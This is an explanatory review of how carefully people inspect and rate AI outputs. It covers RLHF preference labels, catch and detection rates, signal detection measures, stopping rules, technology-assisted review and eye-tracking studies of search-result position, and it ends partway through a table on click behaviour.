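# How Thoroughly People Check and Rate AI Outputs

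## What checking an AI output involves and how it is measured

Human checking of AI outputs means inspecting the text, code, decisions or actions that an AI system produces, either to grade them or to decide whether to use them. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that such oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably. An approval shows that somebody accepted the output, but not how much of it they read.

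### Rating, checking and approving

Checking an AI output takes three main forms. In the first, a rater scores, labels or compares outputs, usually to produce data for training or evaluating a model. A typical task shows the rater a prompt and two answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people did this task while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each participant read a prompt, which they could skip if they lacked the background to judge it, then rated the two answers in turn and chose between them. Each participant did this for 30 prompts.

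The choice becomes a preference label, a record that a rater judged one answer better than the other. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Developers then train the language model itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

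According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analyst typically has only the prompt, the two answers and the label. The analyst can't tell from the label whether the rater read both answers twice or gave up after the first paragraph. The standard method also treats disagreement between raters as noise around one stable preference, and assumes that enough labels will average it out.

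In the second form, a reviewer, who may be a lawyer with a draft contract or anyone who has asked a chatbot a question, checks an answer before using it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some respondents describe searching Google for reputable sources that agree with the answer, and one follows the links when the task is consequential. Another reads the answer through and looks something up only if it seems off, so this person doesn't look up errors that read smoothly.

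The third form is approving an AI agent's actions. An agent carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks its user before running a command or modifying a file in manual permission mode. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means finding out what the system is doing and what the risks are, and intervention, which means having the power and means to stop or change it. An approval prompt gives the reviewer the means to intervene, but the reviewer still has to do the monitoring and can click "approve" without doing it.

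### Looking and noticing

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the place where it stands and then has to notice that something is wrong there. The inspection rate is the share of the material that the reviewer looks at. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer notices among those in the part she looked at. Multiplying them gives the catch rate, the share of all errors that the check catches:

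catch rate = inspection rate × detection rate

Suppose 100 outputs contain 5 errors, and a reviewer checks 60% of the outputs and notices 70% of the errors in them. If the errors are spread evenly, 3 of the 5 are in the outputs she checks, and she notices about 2 of those. Her catch rate is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, and about 3 errors remain undetected.

If she caught every error in the same 60 outputs, her catch rate would rise to 60%. If she inspected all 100 at her current detection rate, it would rise to 70%. But with a fixed amount of time, she can inspect more outputs only by spending less time on each. If she inspected 90% of the outputs and detected 45% of the errors in them, she would catch 40.5% of all errors, slightly less than her current 42%.

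The calculation assumes the outputs she skips are no worse than the ones she reads. If only 1 of the 5 errors is in the 60 outputs she opens, her expected catch rate is 14%, even though she reads just as much.

Radiology offers a well-studied precedent for separating the two steps. In *A two-stage detection model applied to skilled visual search by radiologists*, Swensson (1980) modelled detection as a first stage that selects features worth attention and a second that evaluates them. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classified a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it rested there longer. Search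 accounted for about 30% of the errors, recognition for 25% and decision for 45%, so the radiologists had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed.

Those proportions depend on how people move through the material. For CT scans, which are stacks of image slices, *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* gives a search-error figure of 60% for "scanners", who look across each slice before moving on, and 30% for "drillers", who keep their gaze on one region while they scroll through the stack. The distinction between looking and noticing also applies to text, but the percentages are unlikely to. A nodule is visible in the image, whereas a false date in an AI answer looks exactly like a true one, and the reader may need outside knowledge to spot the error.

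### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Errors that a reviewer flags are hits, errors she doesn't flag are misses, and sound outputs she wrongly flags are false alarms. The catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who flagged every output would score 100%, so a fuller measure also includes false alarms.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to separate two qualities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells errors from sound work. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem the person needs before flagging it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates, where H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate:

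d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the reviewer is lenient and flags an output only on strong evidence. The invented figures below describe three reviewers who each look at all 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught (of 50) | Sound outputs flagged (of 950) | d′ | c |
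|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good discrimination, neutral threshold | 84% | 16% | 42 | 152 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Good discrimination, lenient threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 25 | 22 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Poor discrimination | 50% | 31% | 25 | 295 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The lenient reviewer and the poor discriminator catch the same number of errors, but they need different help. The lenient reviewer could catch 42 errors by flagging on weaker evidence, though this would also raise more false alarms. The poor discriminator would have to flag about 655 sound outputs to catch 42 errors. More knowledge, more time or better information might help that person, while an instruction to be stricter would mostly add false alarms. A lenient threshold may still be sensible where errors are rare and do little harm and each false alarm takes an hour of work.

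The same distinction helps clarify how a persuasive explanation affects a checker. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out two rival predictions about long, rigorous-looking records of an AI system's steps. Such records might make errors harder to tell from sound work, which would lower d′, or they might make checkers more doubtful of everything, which would move c towards rejection. Counting missed errors could not show which prediction is right. The overseers in that study are language models, but the predictions make as much sense for people. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory to people in two online experiments on validating information that an AI system had extracted.

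Results can be hard to compare for two reasons. First, some researchers define a hit the other way round. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, which reverses the sign of c. Second, skipping outputs distorts both d′ and c. If the first reviewer in the table read only 60% of the outputs and passed the rest unread, her overall hit rate would fall to about 50% and her false-alarm rate to just under 10%, so d′ would drop to 1.3 and c would rise to about 0.65. She would appear less able and more lenient, even though she judged the outputs she read the same way as before.

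### What each measure can show

Eye tracking comes closest to observing inspection directly. It records fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in information, which researchers add up into measures such as the total time a reader spent on each word. A passage with no fixations very probably went unread, but a fixation is much weaker evidence that the reader noticed what was there. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that observers had looked at missed lung nodules for longer than one second in 65% of cases. It is also uncertain whether an observer failed to recognise an abnormality or made the wrong decision about it. Researchers usually separate the two with a single cut-off in viewing time, but *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

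Reading time is far easier to collect, because software can log it for every task. It is most useful for catching ratings made too quickly, since a rater who judges a 600-word answer after ten seconds has not read it. Long times are weak evidence of careful reading, because the rater may have left the desk. A drop in reading time is also ambiguous. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found that raters sped up over 20 comparisons while their average ratings held steady, and interpreted this as growing efficiency. But raters who adopted a shortcut early on might show the same pattern.

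Clicks on cited sources are one measure of whether people go beyond an AI answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 1% of the participants' visits to pages with an AI Overview (the summary Google puts above some search results) led to a click on a source cited in it. People may have checked some of the other summaries too, because the researchers matched only the first three cited links, and a person can also verify a summary by searching again or visiting another site. Many questions may not have been worth checking.

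In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that task, the students seldom used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references with the cursor and 12% for clicking them. The sample is tiny, and the researchers note that cursor activity is an incomplete measure of attention.

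Self-reports give a different impression of how often people check. In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verify chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said never and 14 said always. Both kinds of figure can be true, because the 94.7% would include someone who checks one answer in fifty. Self-reports can reveal people's motives, but they are a poor guide to the inspection rate.

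Approval rates are easy to collect, but they don't show how carefully people check requests. If 3% of an agent's requests are harmful and should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves the other 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but stops only about 3% of the harmful requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with either kind of reviewer. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful and whether users approved them.

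Agreement between raters serves as the usual test of label quality. Raw agreement flatters raters when one answer dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which *SpecEval* (2025) defines as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than chance. Two people who each pass 95% of outputs without reading them will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If they agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.05. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of items when 97.77% was expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. There were too few exceptions to show whether the annotators could agree on them, so such a value does not prove careless work.

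Raters can also disagree because their preferences differ. Three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed on which of two options was better in 49% to 63% of cases, depending on the pair of raters, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23, which the paper attributes to real differences in preference. Averaging over more raters makes the rating more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Broukhim and colleagues put the reliability of a single rater of text at 0.24 and that of an average over about nine raters at 0.74.

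Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. If two raters always pick the longer answer, they agree every time, and kappa is 1 if the longer answer comes first in half the pairs. But if the longer answer is better in only 60% of the pairs, both raters are wrong in the other 40%. Adding seven raters with the same habit would not reduce these errors, because averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person. This worry has some basis, since raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues gave longer answers higher scores, whether they read or heard them.

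Seeded errors, which researchers plant in the material, avoid this problem because the correct verdict is known in advance. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged 15 AI outputs, 8 correct and 7 with an error planted in the final conclusion. The reasoning before each error was left intact. Including both correct and incorrect outputs lets researchers count hits and false alarms, and from these calculate d′ and c. Adding eye tracking can also separate errors that people never looked at from those they looked at and accepted.

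How well this method works depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot and how often they appear. Broukhim and colleagues opened each session with a simple version, a sensible answer next to a nonsensical one, and 12 of 106 raters failed it. Passing shows that a rater was paying attention at the start, but it shows little about whether they would spot a plausible false claim an hour later. When nearly half the outputs are wrong, as in the 15-item test, participants soon learn to expect errors, which few people do in ordinary use. Planting errors less often is more realistic but takes longer. If one output in a hundred contained an error, a reviewer would have to go through 700 outputs to meet the seven errors that the 15-item test contains.

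## Why people stop before the check is complete

When a reviewer reads part of an AI answer, sees nothing wrong and moves on, she has set her own inspection rate, usually without thinking of it as a decision. Whatever made her stop is her stopping rule. Psychologists and economists studied stopping rules long before anyone had to check AI outputs, mostly in people choosing among options or looking for information.

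### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a decision-maker who examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches an aspiration level, the boundary between a satisfactory result and an unsatisfactory one. Simon called this satisficing. In his example, a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer of at least that much, without waiting to see whether someone would have paid $25,000. Standard economic theory in the 1950s instead assumed a decision-maker who knows all the options, can work out what follows from each and picks the best.

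Satisficing is attractive because it saves a lot of work. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. A player looking sixteen moves ahead faces about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 because he searched for a good move instead of the best one. However, satisficing makes the choice depend on the order of the options, an idea that the cascade model of web search later built on. Survey researchers also borrowed the term to describe respondents who settle for the first acceptable answer.

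Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce, though a person who finds nothing satisfactory may also widen the search. People who have grown used to good AI answers should therefore become harder to please, but this won't necessarily help them find errors. Unlike a house seller, who knows the price he is accepting, a reviewer who stops after three sound paragraphs doesn't know what is in the fourth, so she can have high standards and still approve an answer with a wrong date there.

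### What another look is worth

Economists also worked out how long a person ought to search. In 1961 George Stigler, who used the purchase of a second-hand car as his example, proposed searching until the cost of one more look equals the gain expected from it. Martin Weitzman extended the idea in 1979 to options that differ in cost and in likely value. His method gives each unexamined option a reservation value z, which solves

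c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of examining the option, X is its unknown value, and E is the average over the possible values of X. The searcher starts with the option that has the highest reservation value and stops when the best find so far beats the reservation values of all the remaining options.

Suppose a user can ask a chatbot for as many drafts as she likes. Their quality varies evenly between 0 and 100, and reading each one takes effort worth 2 points. She should take the first draft that scores at least 80, her reservation value. A new draft beats 80 one time in five, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain is 2 points, which equals the effort of reading it. If reading a draft takes effort worth 8 points, she should take the first that scores at least 60.

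In this example, the best possible rule looks just like satisficing with a well-chosen aspiration level, but it requires the searcher to know more. Simon's paper includes a formula for the house seller's best acceptance price, but the seller needs the probabilities of the offers on every later day to use it. Someone without that information might start high and adjust the price as offers come in. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) allowed that adapting aspiration levels in this way might eventually lead to the same choices as full optimisation. He objected that people facing complicated decisions usually can't estimate the costs and returns of further search.

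Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) argue that simple stopping rules can produce good choices by exploiting the structure of the environment. On this view, stopping early is a mistake only when the rule does not fit the material. A reader who stops checking once an answer sounds competent will do well if such answers are nearly always correct, but badly if errors are written as smoothly as the rest.

Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed in the 1990s, concerns when to leave one source for another. They borrowed a result from biology about animals that feed in patches. An animal gathers food fastest if it leaves a patch when the rate at which it is finding food drops to the average rate it can get across the whole area, counting travel time.

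Suppose a web page gives a reader 10 useful facts in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If each new page takes a minute to find, she learns fastest by leaving after two minutes. That gives her 16 facts in three minutes, including the search, or 5.3 a minute, compared with 5 if she leaves after one minute and 4.75 if she leaves after three. If finding a page takes five minutes, she should stay for three. By the same logic, people have a reason to spend less time on the current answer when a tool can produce the next one in seconds.

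Foraging is a risky model for checking, though, because a reviewer can't properly see what her search is yielding. If she finds no errors in five minutes, the document may be sound, or she may be missing the errors in it.

### When a check pays for itself

For a reviewer with one AI output in front of her, the economists' rule comes down to a short formula. Checking is worth it when

p × d × L > C

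where p is the probability that the output contains an error, d is the detection rate, L is the loss that she prevents by catching the error, and C is the cost of the check. With a 5% chance of an error, a 70% detection rate and a $20 loss, a check saves $0.70 on average. If it costs $1, she should skip it. At a 10% chance of an error, the saving rises to $1.40 and she should check. The break-even point is about 7.1%.

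| Situation (invented figures) | Error probability | Detection rate | Loss to the reviewer | Expected saving | Cost of check | Better choice for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 70% | $20 | $0.70 | $1.00 | Skip |
| More errors | 10% | 70% | $20 | $1.40 | $1.00 | Check |
| Cheaper check | 5% | 70% | $20 | $0.70 | $0.50 | Check |
| Employer bears 90% of the loss | 10% | 70% | $2 | $0.14 | $1.00 | Skip |

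Skipping the check can be sensible even though it lets every error through. In the starting case, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, which cost $1,000 in total. Checking every output also costs $1,000 and still misses 15 errors, which cost another $300. Even if the reviewer caught every error, checking would cost as much as skipping.

The same reasoning applies within a single output. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of containing a $20 error, and each minute of reading costs $0.50. If the first minute gives a 40% chance of catching the error and the second adds 20 percentage points, the first minute saves an average of $0.80 and the second saves $0.40. The second minute costs more than it saves, so the reviewer should stop after one minute, with a catch rate of 40%.

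The formula leaves out some complications. False alarms add work, because somebody has to investigate them. The reviewer may catch an error too late to prevent all of the loss. She also has to guess p, perhaps from how the answer looks or how the last few turned out.

The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. At a 10% error rate, a check would be worth $1.40 to the reviewer and her employer together, but she bears only a tenth of the loss, so she is better off skipping it. Raters often have even less at stake. Someone paid a fixed amount per comparison loses little from one careless label, while the developer and the model's users bear the consequences.

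*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes a similar argument about public officials. Productivity targets, time pressure and approval from superiors can make it rational for an official to go along with the system, especially when the drawbacks of questioning it seem to outweigh the benefits of independent verification. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure those drawbacks, but it identifies a limit on what instructions to be careful can achieve, since officials still have a reason to approve when checking takes time and approving has no downside for them.

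### Testing the cost-benefit account

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. Earlier experiments had generally found that people accepted at least as many wrong answers with explanations as without, even though explanations ought to help people spot them. Some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that checking the explanations had been about as much work as doing the task.

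Their 731 online participants tried to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies had been right 83.5% of the time, so copying the AI offered no clear advantage. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a participant accepted. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, which anyone who followed it could see.

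Without explanations, participants accepted more wrong suggestions on 25×25 mazes than on 10×10 mazes. The highlighted path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on the 25×25 mazes. It reduced overreliance on 50×50 mazes, which take much more work to solve unaided. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and it worked no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

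These results fit the cost-benefit account, but most of them could also be explained more simply by people checking and making mistakes. A larger maze takes more effort to check, and it also makes people who do check more likely to get it wrong. A highlighted path reduces the effort and also raises the detection rate. Since the researchers measured which suggestions people accepted, and not how they looked at the maze, it is hard to tell participants who didn't bother to check from those who tried and failed.

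The experiment with bonuses gives better evidence that effort is partly a choice, because extra money doesn't make people better at solving mazes. The 114 participants worked on large mazes, earning $0.01 for each correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. If the AI errs one time in five, a perfect check adds at most 0.2 cents to expected earnings at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people would earn those amounts in about half a second and half a minute. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in this experiment too, so the bonus was not the only influence.

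Another 76 people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort. They chose five times between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, worth 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, worth fewer credits. The lower amount changed with each choice, and the final gap between the two amounts showed how many credits they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

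Mazes are a favourable setting for this theory. Each has one right answer, the explanations accurately recorded the AI's path, mistakes harmed nobody, and some participants enjoyed the task. A claim in an AI-written report rarely comes with anything as easy to check as a path that crosses a wall, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to reports. The finding that a written explanation can take too much work to help is more worrying for text, where most explanations are written.

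### When the assistant seems to have understood

People act on the chance of error they perceive, which can change even if the actual chance stays the same. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that ask clarifying questions, such as whether the user would rather install a smart lock herself or hire someone. They randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that asked two such questions before answering or to one that answered straight away. Everyone worked through three everyday decisions and received an answer of about 200 words for each. Two of the three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the user needed the lock within one week.

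Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each response, against 80.7 seconds for the others. The gap was similar for responses without errors (53.3 against 75.5 seconds), so it was not just that the others had spent longer puzzling over mistakes. Those who had answered questions also accepted more responses unchanged:

| Measure | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
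|---|---|---|
| Mean review time | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Responses on which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% (difference not significant) |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect responses after the questions, which looks more like a change in threshold than a loss of ability. If any request for a change counts as a flag, d′ (the ability to tell correct from incorrect responses) is roughly 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them, while c (the threshold for flagging) rises from 0 to about 0.38, which means participants were more lenient. These figures are approximate because some participants asked for changes out of personal preference, and those requests also became rarer after the questions.

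The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of responses with an error on one of those topics and 43% of responses with an error elsewhere. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ measurably, but they felt that it understood their needs better and saw less need to double-check its plans. They seem to have lowered their estimate of p in the formula for the topics they had discussed, even though asking who installs the lock gives no information about when it will arrive.

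Zheng and colleagues offer other explanations that their data cannot rule out. The answers reflected each participant's stated preferences, so they may have seemed more carefully made. Participants had also thought about the options beforehand, which could have made the responses quicker to read. Familiarity might account for much of the time saved, but it less easily explains why people accepted more errors on the topics they had just considered.

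People did not always act on the errors they noticed. When the researchers later explained the planted errors, participants said they had noticed the specific problem in 162 responses, yet they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of these. Some may have recognized the problem only after it was explained. Others may have decided it wasn't worth a request, since the decisions were hypothetical and everyone who finished and passed the attention checks received the same £0.20 bonus.

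The difference of nine percentage points in opening sources could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of the questions. Opening the sources would not have exposed the errors, because the faulty paragraphs described their sources accurately but broke the user's requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of this kind and only one found a factual error, which required comparing the response with a source. The pilot was tiny, but the result is what one would expect if people avoid the check that takes more effort.

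### Why so few people open the sources

People seem to open cited sources far less often outside the laboratory. The click rate for sources cited in Google's AI summaries is about 1%. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

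People would stop at the summary if they found it good enough for their purpose. The median summary was 67 words long, so reading it takes well under a minute, while checking a source means loading a page and finding the relevant passage. That isn't worth the effort for someone wondering how long to boil an egg, because a wrong answer would probably do little harm. It is worth the effort for someone looking up a drug dose, but the click rates don't distinguish between these two cases.

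The comparison also doesn't prove that summaries caused people to click less. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of searches with ten or more words, but only 8% of searches with one or two words. Many questions have short answers that readers could have found on the results page without a summary. Pew Research Center checked which pages had summaries by rerunning the March searches in April, at least a week later, so some pages may have looked different when people first saw them. After about two-thirds of all searches, people didn't click a result but kept browsing, either by searching again or by going to another site.

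In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants opened sources for 37% to 46% of responses. They knew their task was to evaluate the answers, and each paragraph had its own source button. The rate was much lower on Google, which suggests that people who open sources when asked to evaluate an answer may rarely do so in ordinary use. However, the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

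### Searches that have to be complete

Some people can't stop searching as soon as the results seem good enough. In litigation, one side may have to hand over the documents relevant to a case from a collection too large to read in full. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which bring together the studies on a scientific question, have a similar problem. Both groups use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from the documents reviewers have already judged and ranks the remaining ones by how likely they are to be relevant. The reviewers then need to decide where to stop and be able to justify that decision.

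*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) sorts the available stopping rules into three families. Sample-based rules use a random sample to estimate how much the review has found. Interventional rules change how the software selects documents so that it produces this estimate during the review. Heuristic rules rely on signs that the review is nearly finished. A common one is to stop when new batches contain few relevant documents, much as a forager leaves a poor patch. This rule offers no guarantee about what remains.

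Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, developed a sample-based rule that does give a guarantee. The target is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reviewers open before they stop. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the procedure is:

1. Before the main review, separate staff judge randomly chosen documents until they have 14 relevant ones.
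2. The main reviewers work through the collection in whatever order they like, without relying on the sample.
3. They stop when they have come across all 14.

The reason is simple probability. If the reviewers had opened only 80% of the relevant documents, the chance that all 14 random ones were among them would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. With 13 documents the chance would be 5.5%, too high for 95% confidence. In general, with r relevant documents in the sample and a recall target t, the reviewers stop at the j-th one they find, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

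Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) of C(r, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. A larger sample lets them leave some of its documents unfound:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Reviewers commonly stop as soon as they have found a target share of the sample, such as 80%, but Lewis and colleagues show that this is too early on average. Reviewers compare their progress with the target after every batch and stop the first time they reach it, so they are especially likely to stop when they have, by chance, found a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection. In a simple case with a 50% target and a sample of ten, the average recall at the stopping point is about 45%.

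Repeating a spot check until it passes can also lead someone to approve a flawed batch. Suppose 5% of a large batch of AI outputs contain errors, and a manager approves the batch if a random sample of 20 has none. The first sample has a 36% chance of passing. If she corrects the errors she finds and draws another 20 after each failure, she has about a 74% chance of approving the batch within three attempts, even though almost all the errors remain.

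A small sample takes less work to collect but can lead to much more reviewing later. If the sample has 14 relevant documents, reviewers have to find all 14, so one hard-to-find document can keep them reading through most of the collection. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test cases, the highest total amount of reviewing over 100 trials was 14 times greater with 14 relevant documents in the sample than with 30. But a larger sample takes a lot of work to collect when relevant documents are rare. For a topic that covered 0.24% of the collection, reviewers had to judge about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one they found.

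A team could apply the rule to AI outputs by treating outputs with errors as the documents to find. If 5% of outputs had errors, finding 14 of those would take about 280 careful checks, and at 1% it would take about 1,400. The team would also need a way to put suspicious outputs first, because in random order reviewers would go through an average of 93% of the outputs before reaching the last of the 14.

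The guarantee also assumes that reviewers will recognise what they are looking for when they open it, which is a safer assumption for legal documents than for AI errors. Recall counts a relevant document as found once a reviewer has opened it. If reviewers open 80% of the faulty outputs but notice only 70% of the errors in them, their catch rate is 56%. The calculation also leaves out any errors that the people judging the sample can't recognise.

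## How position in a ranked list decides what searchers read

Legal reviewers with a recall target have to keep reading until they meet it. Web searchers can stop whenever they like, and most of their clicks go to the top of the results page. They may never look at the lower results, or they may look and still prefer the higher ones because they trust the search engine's ranking. Getting people to read further would help in the first case but would do little about their trust in the ranking.

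### Where searchers look

In 2004 Laura Granka, Thorsten Joachims and Geri Gay published one of the first eye-tracking studies of web search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) describes how its 36 student volunteers used Google to answer ten questions. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives a fuller account and reports 34 recruits, with usable eye recordings for 29. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of a statistician called Michael Jordan, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students chose their own search terms, and software removed advertisements from the results.

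The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but they clicked on the first far more. They usually reached both within two or three fixations and took much longer to get to the third result. They looked at results much less after about the sixth, because only five or six fitted on the screen. Students who scrolled spread their attention more evenly over the rest, so part of the position effect came from the size of the screen.

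The table shows how often students had looked at each result before they clicked.

| Result | Had looked at it before clicking the 1st | Before clicking the 3rd | Before clicking the 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| 2nd | 57% | 83% | 64% |
| 3rd | 30% | 96% | 82% |
| 4th | 17% | 48% | 64% |
| 5th | 9% | 22% | 100% |
| 6th | 4% | 9% | 18% |

On average the students read from top to bottom, but they skipped some results. They also tended to glance at the result just below the one they chose. The recordings don't always show students looking at the result they clicked on, so the eye tracker must have missed some looks. The last column is probably based on only 11 clicks, because every figure in it is a multiple of one eleventh.

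### What happened when the order changed

In a second phase, Joachims and colleagues secretly changed the order of the results. They recruited 22 more students and got usable eye recordings for 16. Some students saw Google's own order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none had suspected anything.

Students with reversed pages looked at more results and clicked further down, at an average position of 4.0 compared with 2.7 for Google's order. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. This suggests that they noticed the poor results and partly made up for them by reading more. But they also accepted worse results. Independent judges ranked the results on each page by quality, with 1 as the best, and the average rank of the results students clicked in the top five positions worsened from 2.67 to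 3.27. Simon's theory would predict this, since aspiration levels fall when good options are scarce.

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, found that students examined badly ordered results more closely but were still less successful. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, found that people searched longer and found the right result less often when it was low on the page, especially when they were looking for a fact.

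The work by Granka, Joachims, Pan and their colleagues should count as one body of evidence. *Eye tracking and online search*, by Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues, says the 2004 and 2007 papers describe the same group's first two experiments.

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, reports an independent repeat of the design with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. Each student saw the same fixed results pages for ten tasks and had up to three minutes per task. The result that Google ranked first received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when moved to second place and still 50% when moved to last. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the reversed pages, where that result came last, and 16.5 seconds on normal ones.

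In the statistical analysis by Schultheiß and colleagues, position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Pan and colleagues had concluded that students trusted Google's order over their own judgement. Ten more years of experience with search engines might explain the difference, but so might the German students' education, since most were studying library science or related subjects. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, so they may have given higher ratings to the results they had already chosen. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using outside judges.

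### Not looking, or trusting the order

Joachims and colleagues compared only the top two results, which students looked at about equally often, to separate the effect of trusting Google's ranking from that of not looking at lower results. Five judges had rated the search results without seeing Google's order. If position didn't affect choices, students should click the better result about equally often whether it was first or second.

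| Order shown | Better result, according to the judges | Clicked only the 1st | Clicked only the 2nd | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | 1st | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Google's | 2nd | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Top two exchanged | 1st | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Top two exchanged | 2nd | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

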